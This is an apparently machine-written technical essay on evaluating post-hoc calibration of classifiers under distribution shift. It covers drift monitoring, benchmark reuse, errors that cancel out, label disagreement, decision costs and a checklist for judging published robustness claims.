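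In 86.8% of 800 tests, the monitor raised an alarm only after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the delay averaged about 40 requests. The remaining tests failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts. But the shifts were easy to detect because all traffic switched at once from harmless requests to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, that part had to reach 20% of the total before the monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time.

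Variation in harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong mixed several kinds of harmless traffic, including code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The reference sample should therefore come from real use, not from the calibration set.

A score monitor detects changes in scores, not losses in accuracy, so an alarm may mean only that the mix of cases has changed in a way the calibrator can handle. Conditional shift can ruin calibration without changing any scores. Detecting it requires labels, and detecting a small shift requires many. Priye and colleagues' monitor, which had labels for 5% of the traffic, detected a 2.5% conditional shift only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

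Hospital B would face the same difficulty. At an accuracy of 84%, it would need about 480 labelled scans for a 5-point fall to equal three standard errors. If doctors check a random 50 scans a month, collecting that many would take almost ten months.

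## What a good or bad result proves

A team that can't keep labelling new data has to rely on earlier test results, its own or published ones. People often read too much into these results. A calibrator can pass because of the shifts someone chose to test, because two errors cancelled, or because an average hid a failure. It can also pass and still lead to worse decisions.

### Results cover only the shifts tested

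The ranking of methods often changes from one dataset to the next. Hekler and colleagues found that splines and isotonic regression did best on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more reliable on medical images. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues found that Venn-Abers calibration, a relative of isotonic regression, ranked fourth on two-class image tasks but barely improved on the uncalibrated model for tabular data. Sometimes the reason is clear, as with structured matrix scaling, which lost to splines more often than it won on tabular datasets with three classes but did better as the number of classes grew.

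Rankings of networks can also change with the dataset and the strength of the shift. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) ranked network designs by ECE on several image datasets and found that the order varied so much that results on one dataset can't guide the choice for another. *CNS-Bench* (2025) ranked networks by lost accuracy and found that the order changed with the contrast of ImageNet photos. Averaging over all strengths of a corruption hides such changes. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical models that combine images and text, every calibration method did worse under shift. By one measure, the paper's own method had the lowest error on eight networks with in-distribution data but on only five under shift.

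The number of independent shifts tested limits what a run of good results can show. A calibrator that helps on all eight shifts tested could still do harm on up to 31% of such shifts, at 95% confidence, because $0.69^8 \approx 0.05$. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 successes in a row. Both calculations assume that the tested shifts are a random sample of those the classifier will face, which is almost never true. The 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet count as far fewer than 95 independent shifts, since they all contain the same photos.

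### Do results on corrupted images carry over?

Much of the evidence on calibration under shift comes from artificial corruptions and may not apply to natural shifts. The largest studies of whether such results carry over measured accuracy, not calibration, and they seem at first to disagree.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and argued that accuracy on shifted data is a misleading measure of robustness. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, the second is more accurate on the shifted data but loses 14 percentage points rather than 5. They therefore measured robustness as the difference between a model's accuracy on shifted data and the accuracy they estimated for a standard model with the same clean accuracy. By this measure, robustness to corruptions was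 only weakly correlated with robustness on ImageNet-V2 (0.24).

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared how well models that label every pixel of a street scene perform on artificially corrupted photos and on photos taken in real bad weather and darkness.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
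|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The two studies addressed different questions. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't adjust for how good each model was on clean photos, and a better model tends to do better everywhere. Their high correlation therefore shows that corruptions can help to pick a good model from a varied group, but not that a technique which helps on corrupted photos will also help on natural ones. Someone testing a calibrator needs to know whether the technique's benefit carries over, so the result of Taori and colleagues is more relevant.

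How similar two images look to a person is also a poor guide to whether results on one kind of image will carry over to the other. Results on images with artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than results on images with artificial fog did.

A calibrator's lead on corruption tests is weak evidence that it will lead at a new hospital. In the calibration results described earlier, corruptions lowered confidence more than new subtypes did, and the energy method, which led on corrupted photos, had no advantage on natural shifts once Roschewitz and colleagues gave temperature scaling the same outliers. Corruption tests are still good for finding bugs and for tracing how error grows as a shift gets stronger.

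### Errors that cancel

Newer networks can appear to become better calibrated when the data change. Hekler and colleagues found that uncalibrated newer networks had an ECE 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while uncalibrated older networks had an ECE 0.016 to 0.051 higher. The newer networks were underconfident before the shift, which partly cancelled its effect.

A hypothetical network starts out underconfident by 9 points. Each step of the shift lowers its accuracy by 6 points and its confidence by 3. For simplicity, the calibrator adds 9 points to every confidence score.

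| Strength of shift | Accuracy | Raw confidence | Raw gap | Calibrated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 77% | −9 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 74% | −6 | +3 |
| 2 | 74% | 71% | −3 | +6 |
| 3 | 68% | 68% | 0 | +9 |
| 4 | 62% | 65% | +3 | +12 |

With or without the calibrator, the network's confidence falls only half as fast as its accuracy at every step. Someone who tested only at strength 3 would miss this and could wrongly conclude that the raw network is perfectly robust and the calibrator harmful.

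Two simple measurements reveal a lucky cancellation. The signed gap on familiar data shows whether the network started with an error that a shift could cancel, and measuring the gap at several strengths of shift shows whether it stays close to zero or only passes through zero. A team that knows its new data will always resemble strength 3 can reasonably rely on the cancellation and leave the network uncalibrated, but it can't count on the same result at strength 1.

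### Benchmarks that everyone reuses

Researchers who train networks on altered images usually leave out the exact corruptions in the benchmark. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this doesn't always make those corruptions new to the network. Slightly shifted copies of a photo laid over each other look a lot like motion blur, so networks trained on such images did better on motion blur without training on it.

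They then made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C's, as measured by a network's internal features. They set the strengths so that a normally trained network would have about the same error rate on the new corruptions as on the old ones. The table gives error rates for three methods of altering the training images.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Advantage over standard training, old → new |
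|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 → 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 → 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 → 1.1 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian were tied on the old benchmark, but Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its robustness gain on the new one. Every data augmentation method tested did worse on the new corruptions. Networks whose robustness came from something else, such as more training data, showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

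Reusing a benchmark can favour some methods even when nobody tunes anything. If 20 equally good calibrators differ only in how well they happen to suit a particular benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1 point of ECE, the best of them will look almost 2 points better than average. People will publish that one and others will build on it, but its advantage won't carry over to an unrelated shift. A larger test set doesn't help, because the advantage comes from the choice of corruptions and not from sampling noise.

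None of these studies includes a comparable experiment on calibrators, but the risk is similar. Roschewitz and colleagues note that most recent work on calibration under shift uses only corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet photos.

Researchers had reused the ImageNet validation photos for years, yet accuracy on them still predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly for the 78 standard models that Taori and colleagues tested. This suggests that reuse did little harm there. It may do more on ImageNet-C, whose main version has only 15 types of corruption, compared with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos. Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting corruption types the way one splits examples, using some for development and quite different ones for the final test. Someone judging a published method can likewise test it on a shift that its authors never used.

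### Conditions hidden in an average

*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compares temperature scaling and isotonic regression under four conditions within one dataset. Temperature scaling slightly improved the Brier score in all four. Isotonic regression worsened it by 0.027, 0.056 and 0.041 in three conditions and improved it by 0.004 in the fourth. Virdee reports that pooling the data hid this reversal and made the result look harmless.

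The numbers don't really support that. Their unweighted average is +0.03, a clear harm, so pooling could have hidden it only if the great majority of the data came from the one good condition. Virdee also doesn't name the dataset, classifier or conditions, or give sample sizes or intervals for the Brier scores. The study is poor evidence about either calibrator, though it illustrates a useful way to report results.

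There is better evidence that averages mislead. When Afrin and Shihab pooled all eight tasks, several language-model judges looked reasonably well calibrated, but their calibration varied greatly between tasks. Su and colleagues' network was off by 2 points on new dogs and by 81 on new big cats.

The remedy is to list the conditions in advance and report the result for each one. But the worst of many small groups will look bad by chance. With 20 groups of 100 patients and a true accuracy of 80%, each group's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest will be about 7 points below the true accuracy on average, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier will seem overconfident in some group. A simulation like the one described earlier for the ECE can estimate how bad the worst group would look by chance alone.

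### Labels when people disagree

The way people produce labels can change a classifier's measured calibration. Suppose 60 of 100 readers say that one sentence follows from another and 40 say it doesn't. A classifier that gives the first answer a probability of 0.60 matches the readers' split exactly. If the dataset keeps only the majority answer, though, predictions like this are always right, and the classifier looks underconfident by 40 percentage points. If each label instead comes from one randomly chosen reader, the predictions are right 60% of the time and the classifier looks calibrated. Majority voting therefore distorts the result, but using a single label per example doesn't do so by itself.

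A change in labelling can also imitate a failed calibrator. If each doctor independently calls a certain kind of scan "sick" with probability 0.70, a majority of three doctors will do so with probability

$$0.70^3 + 3 \times 0.70^2 \times 0.30 = 0.78.$$

A calibrator whose probabilities are correct at a hospital with one reader per scan will give probabilities 8 points too low at a hospital with three readers per scan, even if the patients and scanners are identical.

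Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared two ways of fitting a temperature, using photos with about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs with 100 each. For each of nine combinations of model and dataset, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary labels and an oracle temperature to the full distribution of human labels, then scored both against that distribution. The oracle always had the better Brier score, by only 0.002 to 0.003 on photos, where people rarely disagree, but by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentence pairs.

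The design exaggerates the role of the labels. Dogah fitted the oracle on half of the test set, using the same score as in the test, while the ordinary temperature came from other data and a different loss. On one set of sentence pairs, where the models were right only about half the time, the oracle also cut one model's ECE against the *majority* labels from 0.241 to 0.041. Much of that drop must come from a shift between the two datasets used for fitting. On the other set, ECE against majority labels for the same type of model rose from 0.091 to 0.130, as expected if the labels were the cause.

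Fitting a third temperature to the majority labels of the same examples, with the same loss, would distinguish between the two explanations. Until someone runs that comparison, the photo result supports only a small effect, and the size of the effect for sentences is uncertain.

Matching human disagreement isn't always the right goal. If a laboratory test can settle whether a patient has pneumonia, the classifier's predicted probability should match the test results, however much the doctors disagree.

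### Better probabilities, worse decisions

A calibrator can improve probabilities on average and still move some of them to the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a system accepts an answer if its confidence is at least 0.50 and otherwise sends it to a person for review. Accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and each review has a loss of 0.50. The answers are split evenly between the two types in this table.

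| Share right | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The calibrator improves the one-term Brier score by 0.004. But the system now reviews the second type of answer, which raises the cost of each such answer from 0.40 to 0.50 and the average cost from 0.30 to 0.35.

Afrin and Shihab found a much larger rise for their language-model judges, using the same threshold and review cost. When they fitted Platt scaling on all the tasks except the one they tested, the average cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728 and the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%. They attribute this to the scores that Platt scaling pushed below the threshold.

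That can't be the whole explanation. Reviewing 63% of the answers accounts for only 0.315 of the cost, so the accepted 37% must have cost about 1.12 each, compared with about 0.51 each before. Afrin and Shihab don't state the cost of a wrong acceptance, but it must be above 1, so 0.50 is the wrong threshold even for perfect probabilities. Reviewing everything would have cost 0.50, less than either policy. They also give no Brier score for this pooled version of Platt scaling, so the probabilities may not have improved. The result is a good reason to measure the cost of decisions directly, but the size of the increase may not apply to other systems.

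If a wrong acceptance costs $c$ and a review costs 0.50, a team with perfectly calibrated scores gets the lowest cost those scores allow by accepting whenever the predicted probability of being right exceeds $1 - 0.50/c$. Calibration under shift is rarely perfect, so the team should calculate the cost of its actual rule on the shifted data, with and without the calibrator, and compare it with the cost of reviewing everything.

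### What it costs to prove a failure

Afrin and Shihab also built a rule for rejecting a calibrator on a new task. It starts from the minimum calibration error implied by a drop in accuracy, and subtracts a safety margin for each quantity that has to be estimated. With accuracy $A$ and mean calibrated confidence $C$, the error on the new task is at least

$$|A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}| - |C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}| - |A_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{old}}| - 4\epsilon_{\text{old}} - 2\epsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4(K+1)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

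Here $n$ is the number of labels from a task, $K$ is the number of calibrators being tested and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. The rule rejects a calibrator if this bound exceeds 0.10.

With six calibrators, a 5% risk and 16 labels per task, the margins add up to 2.7. That is more than any possible difference in accuracy, so the rule rejected nothing in 2,688 real cases. With 1,024 labels per task, the margins still add up to 0.33, and in simulations built from the judges' scores, the rule rejected only 13% of the calibrators whose true error was above 0.10. Because the rule calculates a minimum, a calibrator it doesn't reject may still be very bad.

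Most of this requirement comes from going through the old task. If we instead average the difference between confidence and correctness on the new task alone, the same kind of worst-case guarantee needs a margin of about 0.10 for all six calibrators with 1,024 labels. Ordinary standard errors need an even smaller margin. If mean confidence is 90% and true accuracy is 70%, about 130 labels give an 80% chance of showing that the error exceeds 10 points. A large error in one direction therefore takes fairly few labels to prove. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so finding them requires separate estimates at different confidence levels.

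Proving success is much harder than proving failure. Suppose a team uses ten bins, with accuracy around 80%, and wants to be 95% sure that no bin is off by more than 5 points. It needs about 500 labels per bin, or 5,000 in all, even if every measured gap is exactly zero. The proof would apply only to data like those 5,000 examples.

### Judging a published claim

These checks cover most of the ways in which a claim of robust calibration can go wrong:

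1. Find out when the authors froze the calibrator, and whether they chose it, or its settings, after seeing shifted results.
2. Look for the uncalibrated model on every shifted test set, with a proper score as well as the ECE.
3. Count the independent hospitals, cameras or tasks, not the images. Check that at least one shift is natural and resembles the intended use.
4. Compare the signed gap on familiar and shifted data. A low error after the shift means little if the classifier started out underconfident.
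5. Check whether competing methods had the same extra data, such as outliers or labels from several sources.
6. See whether the method was developed on the same benchmark that supplies its best results.
7. Look for the worst condition, with its sample size and interval.
8. Ask who labelled each dataset and how they settled disagreements.
9. If the probabilities will trigger an action, look for the cost of that action on shifted data.

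A pass shows at most that this frozen calibrator improved this classifier's probabilities on the populations tested, by an amount within the reported interval. The same conclusion holds for any mixture of those populations, because the average score on a mixture is the weighted average of the separate scores. Extending it to a new population requires an argument that each confidence level will be about as reliable there as it was in the tested populations.

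A clear failure on one shift refutes a claim that the calibrator is robust in general. In the invented hospital results, the team can say that hospital A's calibrator made the probabilities worse at hospital B. They can't say why, or conclude that temperature scaling is the wrong method there. On the new scanner, the interval includes both harm and help, so the result is inconclusive, and the team needs more labelled X-rays to tell which it is.
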